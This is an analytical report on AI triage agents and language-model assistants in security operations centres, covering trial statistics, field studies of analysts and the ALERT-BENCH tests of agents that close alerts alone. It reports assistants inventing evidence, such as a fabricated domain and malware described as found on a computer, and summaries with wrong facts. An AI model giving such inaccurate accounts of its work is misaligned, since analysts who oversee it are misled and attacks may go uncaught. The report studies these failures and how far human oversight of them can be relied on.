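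Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the usual formulas. If *H* is the share of attacks that the analyst reports and *F* the share of harmless emails, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity index *d′* measures how well the analyst tells attacks from harmless emails. (It is separate from sensitivity in the sense of recall, which also depends on the threshold.) The criterion *c* is the threshold. It is zero when the analyst leans neither way, and positive when they need strong evidence to report an attack.

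The next table applies these formulas to the 20 emails the agent labelled harmless. The last two rows are calculated from Bono's published averages.

| | Control group | Verdict group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks reported (*H*) | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails reported (*F*) | 35% | 14% |
| Sensitivity index *d′* | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.28 | +0.49 |

The verdict group's threshold was much higher than the control group's, and its ability to tell the emails apart (*d′*) was slightly lower. If the verdict group had kept the control group's *d′* of 1.34 and changed only its threshold, it would still have missed 43% of the attacks, so the higher threshold accounts for about 26 of the 29 extra percentage points of missed attacks. The small fall in *d′* may not be real, because averaging over people with different thresholds tends to lower it.

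Similar averages could also arise if some analysts accepted the agent's verdict outright on some emails and ignored it on the rest. The misses would then imply that they deferred on about 35% of emails, but the fall in false alarms would imply about 60%. A shift in threshold fits both numbers better, though the trial is too small to rule out deference. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared the two explanations in experiments on numerical readings and found that a mixture of them fitted best.

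The difference matters to a SOC because an analyst with a high threshold will still report blatant attacks that the agent has labelled harmless, whereas an analyst who defers to the agent will miss those as well as subtle ones.

### Was the shift rational?

An analyst who knows that 95% of harmless verdicts are correct should demand more evidence before overruling one. According to Locke and Robinson, the threshold that earns the most is

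*c* = ln(*β*) / *d′*

where *β* is the odds that an email is harmless, multiplied by the value of judging a harmless email correctly and divided by the value of catching an attack. In the pile labelled harmless, the odds were 19 to 1 and an attack was worth four times as many points, so *β* was 19 × ¼ = 4.75. With a *d′* of 1.18, the best threshold is about +1.3.

The verdict group's threshold was only +0.49. Under the trial's scoring, these analysts trusted the agent's verdicts that cases were harmless too little. To score the most points, a participant would have had to report only the most blatant of these cases and miss about 77% of the attacks among them.

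An analyst who accepted all 25 of the agent's verdicts without reading the emails would have earned 35 points out of 40. The verdict group's averages work out to about 33 points and the control group's to 29. Accepting every verdict would also have been very fast, and the pay scheme rewarded speed. Microsoft had safeguards against bad-faith submissions, but an analyst who skimmed each email and agreed with the agent could have done very well.

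People often adjust too little in laboratory tasks of this kind. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) asked volunteers whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers combined their own judgement with the aid's about as well as the least efficient strategies the researchers considered. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. So a SOC that buys a better agent can't assume its analysts will rely on it to the right degree.

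All of this depends on counting a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm may waste ten minutes, but a missed phishing email can lead to a stolen account. The next table compares three ways of handling the 20 emails labelled harmless. It measures the harm from errors in units of one false alarm and leaves out the time spent reading. For analysts who cannot see the verdict, it uses the control group's error rates.

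| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Close all unread | Review with verdict shown | Review with verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 48.7 | 23.7 |

Closing every alert does the least harm if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Review with the verdict shown does the least harm between about 5 and 14 times, and review with the verdict hidden does the least harm above that. The verdict group's behaviour was therefore reasonable for a SOC where a miss is roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, analysts who behave the same way trust the verdict far too much, and the ideal analyst would report most of the alerts.

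Human review is harder to justify when attacks are rarer. If only one closed email in 5,000 were an attack, as can happen with ordinary security alerts, a miss would have to be well over a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm before it was worth reviewing the closed emails with the agent's verdict shown. Reported phishing is an unusually good case for human review because employees have already picked out the suspicious emails.

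### Should the agent close harmless emails unseen?

Bono argues that it is right for Microsoft's product to close the emails it labels harmless. Showing these emails to analysts takes a lot of time and, in Bono's view, adds little protection, because analysts usually agree with a harmless verdict.

How often analysts agree with the agent is a poor measure of their review's value, which comes from the cases where they disagree and are right. The verdict group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless, all of which would have been missed if the agent had closed those alerts automatically.

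Bartlett and McCarley describe a formula for the combined recall of the analyst and the agent. It adds the share of attacks that the agent flags and the analyst confirms to the share that the agent misses and the analyst catches. If the agent's recall is 80% and the analyst sees its verdict, combined recall is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54, or about 81%. The table uses the same method for each arrangement, with a queue of 25 emails that includes 5 attacks. These are calculations from the published averages, and nobody in the trial worked under the first or third arrangement.

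| Arrangement | Recall | False alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closes harmless verdicts unseen | 70% | 0.5 | 13 minutes |
| Analyst reviews everything with verdicts shown | 81% | 3.2 | 50 minutes |
| Analyst reviews the harmless pile with verdicts hidden | 87% | 7.2 | 60 minutes |
| Analyst works without the agent | 82% | 7.1 | 57 minutes |

(The last row uses error rates by type of email, which give a slightly higher recall than the 79% that Bono reports for the control group.)

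Automatic closure takes about three-quarters less time than showing analysts everything, but its recall is about 11 percentage points lower. When analysts review everything with the verdicts shown, their recall is about the same as in manual work, and they raise fewer than half as many false alarms.

Analysts also discarded some attacks that the agent had caught. When they checked the malicious verdicts of an agent with 80% recall, they dismissed 12% of the real attacks it had flagged, which reduced recall under automatic closure to 70%. When the verdict group read the whole queue, it lost about as many attacks by overruling correct malicious verdicts as by accepting incorrect harmless ones. A SOC that wants to raise recall could start by asking for a second opinion whenever an analyst overrules a malicious verdict, which would take much less time than reading every alert the agent marked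 harmless.

With the agent's verdict shown, an analyst would spend 37 minutes reviewing the emails it marked harmless and catch 0.54 attacks on average, or about one every 70 minutes. If each false alarm takes another ten minutes to resolve, this review is worthwhile if catching an attack is worth more than about two hours of an analyst's time. Hiding the verdict is worthwhile if catching an attack is worth more than about three hours. In Microsoft's original sample, where 12% of emails were attacks, these thresholds would be nearly four hours and nearly six.

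If one missed email in a hundred led to a 1,000-hour clean-up, an organisation would lose an average of ten hours per miss and should review the emails the agent marked harmless. But the employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it and may not have clicked on anything. Most of the danger is to colleagues who received the same message. Microsoft says another part of its software uses the agent's verdict to look for similar threats and propose a response, so wrongly marking an email harmless could also leave those colleagues' copies in place.

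The case for automatic closure gets stronger as the agent improves. At 95% agent recall, the three arrangements with the agent would catch about 84%, 86% and 88% of attacks. An analyst who read the emails the agent judged harmless, with its verdict shown, would then spend more than four hours for each attack found, even if 20% of all emails were attacks. Bono expected the agent's accuracy to rise after the trial, and a SOC with a much better agent could reasonably close most of the alerts it judged harmless without an analyst reading them.

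Without automatic closure, some organisations may also do worse than the control group. Bono suggests that some had found too few attacks per hour to justify assigning analysts to reported emails. For them, 70% recall from 13 minutes' work is a large improvement. Analysts should still read any waiting flagged emails first, since those contain far more attacks.

The 87% recall for hidden verdicts is probably too high. It assumes that analysts would do as well on the harmless pile as the control group did on a mixed queue, where attacks were four times as common. When attacks are rarer, analysts would probably need stronger evidence before flagging one, even with the verdict hidden (the prevalence effect). Real misses would also be harder to spot than the planted ones, so the 81% recall for visible verdicts is too high as well.

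A SOC could combine the two kinds of review by asking analysts to record their own verdict before showing them the agent's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this order with untrained volunteers who searched mammograms for tumours. They missed fewer tumours when software marked suspicious areas after their own search than when the marks were present from the start, without raising more false alarms. When the marks were optional, volunteers asked for them on only 34% of images, so a SOC would have to make viewing the agent's verdict a required step.

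This would take at least as long as manual triage. It could also make people less careful on their first look. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people examined less of an image when they expected software to mark it afterwards. It therefore makes most sense for closures where a miss would do the most damage, such as those involving emails to staff who can approve payments.

Automatic closure also affects what the SOC learns about its agent. Microsoft says the product's performance page shows daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used. None of these would change if the agent began to miss more attacks. Analysts can correct a verdict on an email and save the correction as a lesson for similar cases. But if they read only the emails labelled malicious, nearly all their corrections will concern false alarms, and the lessons could gradually teach the agent to flag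 fewer emails. Reviewing a sample of the closed alerts would help correct this.

### The Dropzone study

Another 2025 experiment produced much more favourable results for human supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone AI's investigation software. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. The alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data and the company had no influence on the content.

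One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned failed logins to Microsoft's sign-in service. Participants had to decide whether each needed further action. The manual group used Amazon's and Microsoft's standard security tools. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of those with the software were right about the first alert, compared with 68% of the manual group. For the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Those with the software investigated the two alerts 45% and 61% faster, respectively.

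(The alliance describes these gains as "22–29% more accurate", but they are percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the manual group, which doesn't fit the alliance's own numbers.)

The alliance's accounts of the study mention no wrong AI verdicts, planted or otherwise, and with only two alerts there were few chances for one to occur. The study can therefore show how much accurate software helps analysts, but not whether they notice its errors.

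This omission could matter a lot, because Microsoft's trial would have found only a benefit if it had included no planted errors. On the 23 emails per queue that the agent labelled correctly, the verdict group was right about 86% of the time and the control group 68%, an 18-point gain close to the Dropzone result. On the 2 emails that the agent got wrong, the verdict group was right only 50% of the time, while the control group was still right about 68%.

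Confidence averaged 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 in both groups, even though the manual group was wrong about a third of the time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether analysts checked carefully enough, although Virtualization Review took them as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance.

The alliance also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the software group. The alliance attributes this to fatigue, but two alerts seem too few to tire a professional analyst, and the second may have been harder to document. The software group's smaller decline contrasts with the Oak Ridge test, where all six SOAR products led to worse tickets than manual work.

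Dropzone AI describes both alerts as tier 2 investigations and says its software can also fully automate tier 1 triage. The study did not test that claim. An attack the software had wrongly closed at tier 1 would never have reached the participants.

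## Language-model assistants observed inside working SOCs

In the Microsoft and Dropzone experiments, researchers gave people alerts and told them to reach a verdict, whereas in daily work analysts decide when to open a tool and what to ask it. At one monitoring company, analysts mostly asked a language model to explain commands and improve their writing, and rarely asked whether something was an attack. In a university SOC, where an assistant drafted whole tickets, analysts changed a third of its verdicts but accepted every benign verdict.

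### What analysts ask a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks, and just over half were tier 1. They could use the model for any work task through a web page. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, so it received only what analysts typed, and company policy barred them from entering confidential data.

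The most common task, at 31% of queries, was understanding or writing commands. Attackers and system administrators both run long, cryptic commands, and an analyst who found one in a log would paste it into the assistant and ask what it did. In another 22% of queries, analysts asked for help with text, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) used software to sort what appear to be the same logs by topic, and found that about 40% of use involved making sense of complex strings of text.

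Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, all from seven people. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That may be true, but the model also lacked context for a verdict, such as who had run a command or whether the customer's IT staff ran the same one every night. Analysts might ask for verdicts much more often if the model could search the SIEM.

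Analysts also received judgements they had not asked for, because GPT-4's explanations often included a command's inferred purpose and any suspicious behaviour. One answer described a command as an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password, which already gives an analyst most of a verdict.

The researchers classified the questions but not GPT-4's answers, and they had no record of how the alerts were resolved, so they could not measure whether the answers were right or whether investigations became faster or more accurate. If GPT-4 mistook a malicious command for routine maintenance and the analyst closed the alert, the exchange would look like an ordinary short conversation in the logs.

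Thirteen analysts used the model for only a month or two. Nine showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two longer-term users kept using it despite apparent errors. Analysts can only react to errors they notice, so their reactions don't show how many they overlooked. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, has announced a follow-up that will combine two years of logs with analysts' own accounts.

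The pattern probably extends beyond eSentire. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 posts from Reddit forums for security practitioners. Incident response and triage were the most discussed uses of language models, but posts about actual adoption tended to involve lower-risk tasks whose results were easier to check. The researchers could not confirm who the posters were or where they worked.

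### An assistant that drafts the ticket

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes the Companion, an assistant that does most of an investigation, not just a small part such as explaining a command. Two doctoral students built it while working as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC. Given a ticket, it checks the outside address against threat databases, searches the SIEM for the internal device involved, traces the device to its owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read data but cannot change anything.

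*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, February 2026) reports a first test of the Companion on eight real tickets. The two students handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the Companion, and reported a time saving of about 40%. Familiarity with the case distorted the comparison. Work with the Companion took 56% less time than manual work when it came second, but only 4% less when it came first. Comparing only first attempts is fairer, and these averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the Companion, a saving of 37%. However, each average covers a different set of four tickets, and the students had built the tool themselves.

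The Companion made one of its early mistakes on an alert for SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a web request. It relied on the alert's label and on VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the web server. When the analyst asked it to check the traffic itself, the request turned out to be for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the Companion changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The same check could expose a wrong benign verdict, but an analyst has less reason to ask for it when the Companion hasn't recommended isolating a server.

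From 29 April 2026, other analysts could choose to use the Companion on live tickets. SOC managers allowed only the more experienced analysts to take part, to reduce the risk that its errors would go unnoticed. By the end of July, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets.

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It presented its findings as text, and analysts would not accept them even when they were correct. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand. After four weeks, when the Companion had processed only three tickets, the researchers made it attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, as analysts did in their own reports. Use then rose sharply, and in the last four weeks measured, the Companion handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots were probably the main reason, although the researchers also revised the Companion's instructions in July and analysts wrote their own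 versions of them.

A screenshot is good evidence that a lookup took place and of what it returned, because the model can invent text but could not produce the image. It does not show that the lookup was relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference notes linked to a known piece of malware as an example. The Companion reported the malware as though it had been found on the user's computer, and looked it up on VirusTotal. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but unrelated to the computer. The analyst rejected the verdict.

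Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious domain had come from, and it turned out that the Companion had made it up. Analysts added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, so they often looked some things up themselves. But the records do not show how carefully anyone read the rest, because an analyst who studied every screenshot could leave much the same trail as one who pasted in the draft unread.

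The time saving in daily use is less certain than in the first test, because nobody timed the manual work. The three heaviest users estimated how long tickets took by hand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

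The researchers estimated a time saving of 30–50%, based partly on what these analysts told them afterwards. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was, but analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked those it would handle well. A2 said the time saved went into analysing tickets in more depth. Towards the end of the study A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", so at least one experienced analyst had given up manual triage within a few months.

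### Which verdicts analysts changed

The median ticket kept 96.7% of the Companion's draft, by a measure of word overlap, but analysts kept its verdict on only 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* treats the changed verdicts and recommendations as a sign that analysts did not place too much trust in the Companion.

The direction of the changes makes this less reassuring. The published totals are enough to work out how each kind of draft ended up:

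| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts, quite possibly correctly, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so, as with AACT's error rate, an attack that both the machine and the analysts dismissed would not appear in these figures. The researchers acknowledge that the Companion's reasoning influenced the analysts. In Microsoft's trial, which planted wrong verdicts, analysts accepted nearly half of the false "harmless" labels.

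Many of the downgrades were sensible. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at this university often set up these tunnels, but the Companion lacked that information. However, an intruder's tunnel would trigger the same rule.

In all 26 cases the analysts also deleted the Companion's expression of doubt before filing the report. This makes the ticket tidier but removes a clue for anyone rechecking the most doubtful closures later. A SOC could avoid this by storing the Companion's original verdict alongside the analyst's.

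### Summaries by people, by a model and by both

The Companion study could not separate the analyst's judgement from the draft's influence, because no one wrote the same reports without a draft. An earlier experiment at Google came closer to separating them. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues worked with 18 of the company's security analysts between July and December 2024 for *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, so the model's error rates are a poor guide to newer models, though the way people edit drafts may have changed less.

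The model summarised 50 closed incidents from the investigators' notes. Analysts then compared its summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and got facts wrong in 42%. In one case its summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run.

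In the next stage, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%.

This is a good result for people and models working together, but the comparison favoured the edited drafts. Investigators had written the originals during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the editors knew they were in a study of summaries. The 67 new summaries written from scratch in the same experiment would have made a fairer comparison. The judges were also choosing the better summary, so their choices don't show that every error was gone.

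The drafts shaped what the editors produced. The median draft was 349 characters before editing and 345 afterwards, compared with 264 for the original human summaries. Editors changed a median of 27% of the text. Kramer and colleagues infer that editors largely kept the draft's structure and many of its details. They warn that tired reviewers could let some errors through, and suggest that a SOC regularly check a sample of summaries.

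Participants in the experiment took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft summary and 310 to write one from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Google (2024) had earlier announced that generative AI let its staff write summaries 51% faster. The experiment's participants had to read up on each incident first, which may have hidden some of the time saved.

Writing the summary can also help analysts check the investigation. One analyst valued it because it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and confirm that the evidence added up. An analyst who receives a finished summary can skip this check without meaning to.

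### How checking could fade

None of these studies tracked how carefully analysts checked a tool as they got used to it. The best evidence on this comes from interviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience using language models or from expectation.

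Participants rated five risks: hallucination (made-up output), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. They rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few participants admitted they did not always verify a model's output. The true number may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate to researchers how careful they are.

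Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about a subject trust the model's suggestions more.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people drift towards accepting output uncritically.
- **Time pressure:** a heavy workload makes the model's answer an attractive shortcut.
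- **Burnout and fatigue:** exhausted people have less energy for critical thought.
- **Presentation bias:** the model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- **Identification:** people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

These explanations come from practitioners, and the interviews could not test which matter most. Several would make each other worse. For example, a tired analyst with forty alerts waiting has a strong reason to accept the assistant's fluent explanation, particularly if its last hundred were right.

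A SOC manager gave the clearest description of how people might gradually stop checking a model's work. The manager said that people use a model in everyday life and find that it works, then use it for security and find that it works there too. At some point they skip a review because that is easier, and "then they skip it again and again". Eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Thurner and colleagues classify this account as the manager's expectation, so it should not count as evidence that this had happened in a SOC.

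The prediction is plausible because skipping a check saves time immediately, while any resulting mistake usually stays hidden. Suppose an assistant wrongly clears one ticket in 50. An analyst who used it on 42 tickets, as A2 did with the Companion, would have about a 43% chance of encountering no such error. If one did occur, an analyst who had skipped the check would probably not find out. In either case, checking would seem to have been unnecessary.

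The analysts who used the Companion had reason to be careful because they were experienced, knew the tool was a research project, and used it at their own risk. Those conditions may not last. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* suggests that trust might change if managers formally approved the tool. Approval could well make analysts less careful, because they would no longer feel solely responsible for relying on it.

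Most interviewees favoured having a person verify the model's output, and some already did this. One engineer said that experienced colleagues reviewed the output and cross-checked it by hand. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on the attention that interviewees expected to fade. Many also wanted the model to explain its reasoning. Another engineer had seen models give plausible reasons for wrong answers, which could make an analyst more confident in a mistake.

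### Who makes the decision

Supporters of assistants can reply that an analyst still makes every decision, so an assistant is much safer than automatic closure. A good deal of evidence supports this. eSentire's analysts rarely asked for verdicts, and the Companion's users changed a third of those they received. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports similar caution at a multinational company, where two researchers spent six months in the SOC building tools with its staff. Analysts disliked the first version of a tool that wrote database searches, partly because it filled in generic or invented values. They used it more after the researchers let them supply the relevant logs and added examples from the analysts' work. Even then, they checked its output before relying on it.

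But an assistant can still influence decisions that analysts make themselves. At the same company, a new recruit started investigations with the assistant's account of an alert's root cause, "to get an approach for the investigation", and thought it could help train other beginners. An experienced analyst can compare that account with many earlier cases, but a beginner may not think of the explanations it leaves out and would then look only for evidence related to the assistant's account.

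Singh and colleagues recommend offering evidence without a verdict for most investigative work. This would reduce the assistant's influence but not remove it, because someone or something still has to choose which evidence to display, and leaving out one record can steer an analyst towards closing the alert. Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. Hahn and colleagues cite a study of an AI tool with built-in explanations, which analysts used little and which did not make them more accurate.

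The reply is therefore strongest for narrow tasks. If GPT-4 explains one part of a command, an analyst can check that part in the manual and still has to investigate the alert. When the Companion has gathered the evidence, written the report and labeled the alert benign, the analyst who signs it has to look for a reason to disagree, often using only the evidence the Companion collected. Although the analyst is formally in charge in both cases, the second is much closer to approving an automatic closure than to investigating.

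## Language-model agents that investigate alerts alone: the ALERT-BENCH tests

When a triage agent closes an alert automatically, no analyst signs the ticket, so the SOC depends entirely on the agent's judgement. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) tests that judgement with ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark in which an agent starts with one alert and has to find its own evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, organised in five common ways, wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that came from an attack. The paper's redesigned agent, AIDA, wrongly closed 3.1%. The redesign is promising, but the test is narrow enough that a very simple playbook would have beaten AIDA on the same alerts.

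### How a triage agent works

A language model reads and writes text but cannot run searches itself, so a triage agent pairs it with software that can. The software gives the model the alert, instructions and a list of available searches. The model replies with a request, such as one for all alerts involving one internet address in the past hour. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything so far and either requests another search or gives a verdict. It stops when it judges that it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on searches.

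The same model could reach opposite verdicts on an alert depending on which search it chooses. Suppose a web server raises an alert because someone requested a page that does not exist. A mistyped link could cause this. If the agent searches for other requests from the same address and finds hundreds for missing pages, someone is probably guessing page names to find hidden parts of the site. If it searches for the page name in the alert, it may find only the original alert.

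Tsegai and colleagues loaded a SIEM with four days of logs from a public dataset, in which an attack runs alongside ordinary activity. Agents could list related alerts, search for a user or address, count alerts over time and look for unusual patterns. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

### Five ways to organise one model

The paper gives some results only as rates, from which the counts below follow.

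| Approach | How it reached a verdict | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then the model's critique and revision of its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
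| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | An investigation, then checking questions that the model wrote and answered itself | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts. CoVe missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

GPT-4.1 escalated 199 of these 225 alerts under at least one of the five approaches. But a SOC could not simply run all five and escalate every alert that any of them escalated, because that would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

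### Why the agents closed real attacks

The transcripts of all 6,235 investigations show what the agents looked at before each verdict. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that had found nothing.

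An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if searches come back empty more often for harmless alerts than for attacks. The published counts for ALERT-BENCH imply that agents found no records in about 20% of their investigations of attack alerts and about 18% of those of harmless ones, so finding nothing was almost no help in telling the two apart. More searching did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty but only 11.9% after two empty results, although some of the alerts with empty results may also have been harder to judge for other reasons.

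The model's verdicts became less accurate when it was asked to review them. With Self-Refine, it changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had retrieved no new records. Most changes turned closures into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. With CoVe, the model corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A vendor's assurance that its agent double-checks its work is therefore little evidence of accuracy without figures on how the checks change its verdicts.

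The agents also investigated alerts no more thoroughly before closing them than before escalating them. The average number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%, and in four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned records before a closure than before an escalation. For ReAct, the averages were 0.92 and 1.24. Some of this is reasonable, since most closures concerned routine events such as successful email logins. But none of the five designs accounted for the fact that an analyst can correct a wrong escalation but may never review a wrong closure.

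### AIDA and the evidence needed for closure

AIDA, short for Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis, divides the work among three roles, all played by the same language model:

1. An investigator chooses searches, up to five in a round, and commits to a written verdict that cites the evidence. Ordinary software runs the searches and records separately whether each one succeeded, failed or found nothing.
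2. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
3. A judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, then either decides or asks for another round, up to a maximum of three.

The rules of evidence deliberately differ for escalating and closing an alert. The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, and either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to close. The investigator's instructions add that a lack of related events is not evidence of harmlessness, and that signs of an attacker's tool in the alert itself are enough reason to escalate. For the London and New York sign-ins, finding no other suspicious activity would not be enough to close the alert, but a record showing that the New York address belonged to the company's VPN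 might be.

With GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so nearly all the additional escalations were alerts that an analyst should have seen. AIDA also reversed the earlier pattern by searching more before closing an alert (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

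The challenger and judge reduced false alarms but did not produce the fall in misses. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false escalation. Without them, the investigator's own verdicts would have caught the same 218 attack alerts, with 43 false alarms instead of 12. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each caught 50, but the investigator alone processed less than a fifth as much text.

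The fall in misses therefore probably came from the investigator's instructions and from better searching. Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included a search that returned no results, compared with 97 to 208 for the other approaches. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the closure rule by itself, so its contribution is unknown. A SOC could try that rule first, since adding it to an existing agent's instructions takes very little work.

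AIDA's results also depend on the model it uses. Of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test, it caught 50 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, but only 5 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 4 31B it caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms, while with GPT-4.1 it raised 1. A SOC whose vendor changes the underlying model should test the agent again.

### At one attack alert per thousand

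Attack alerts are far rarer in a real queue than in this sample. The next table applies the measured error rates to 100,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks, and assumes the harmless alerts are as easy to judge as those in ALERT-BENCH.

| System | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40 | About 100 | 38% |
| CoVe | 70 | About 6,700 | 0.4% |
| AIDA's investigator, without the judge's corrections | 3 | About 4,200 | 2% |
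| AIDA | 3 | About 1,200 | 8% |

The judge looks much more useful here than in the original sample, because it spares analysts about 3,000 false alarms. The estimate for AIDA rests on only 12 errors, though, so the true figure could reasonably be between about 700 and 2,000.

Compared with Direct-Prompt, AIDA would catch 37 more attack alerts and raise about 1,100 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, analysts would spend roughly five hours for every additional attack alert caught. That time is worth spending if the alert is the only sign of an intruder, but not if it is the hundredth from a scan the SOC already knows about. The computing cost is small compared with the cost of analysts' time, at about 11 cents per alert for AIDA and 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

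### Two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed 7 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

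Such a playbook would work badly in most SOCs, where broken links and mistyped addresses trigger the same kind of rule every day. The difficult task for an analyst is telling harmful web errors from harmless ones, and this sample contained no harmless ones. The results can show that the five ordinary approaches failed at an easier task, but they are much weaker evidence that AIDA would be able to tell the two kinds of error apart.

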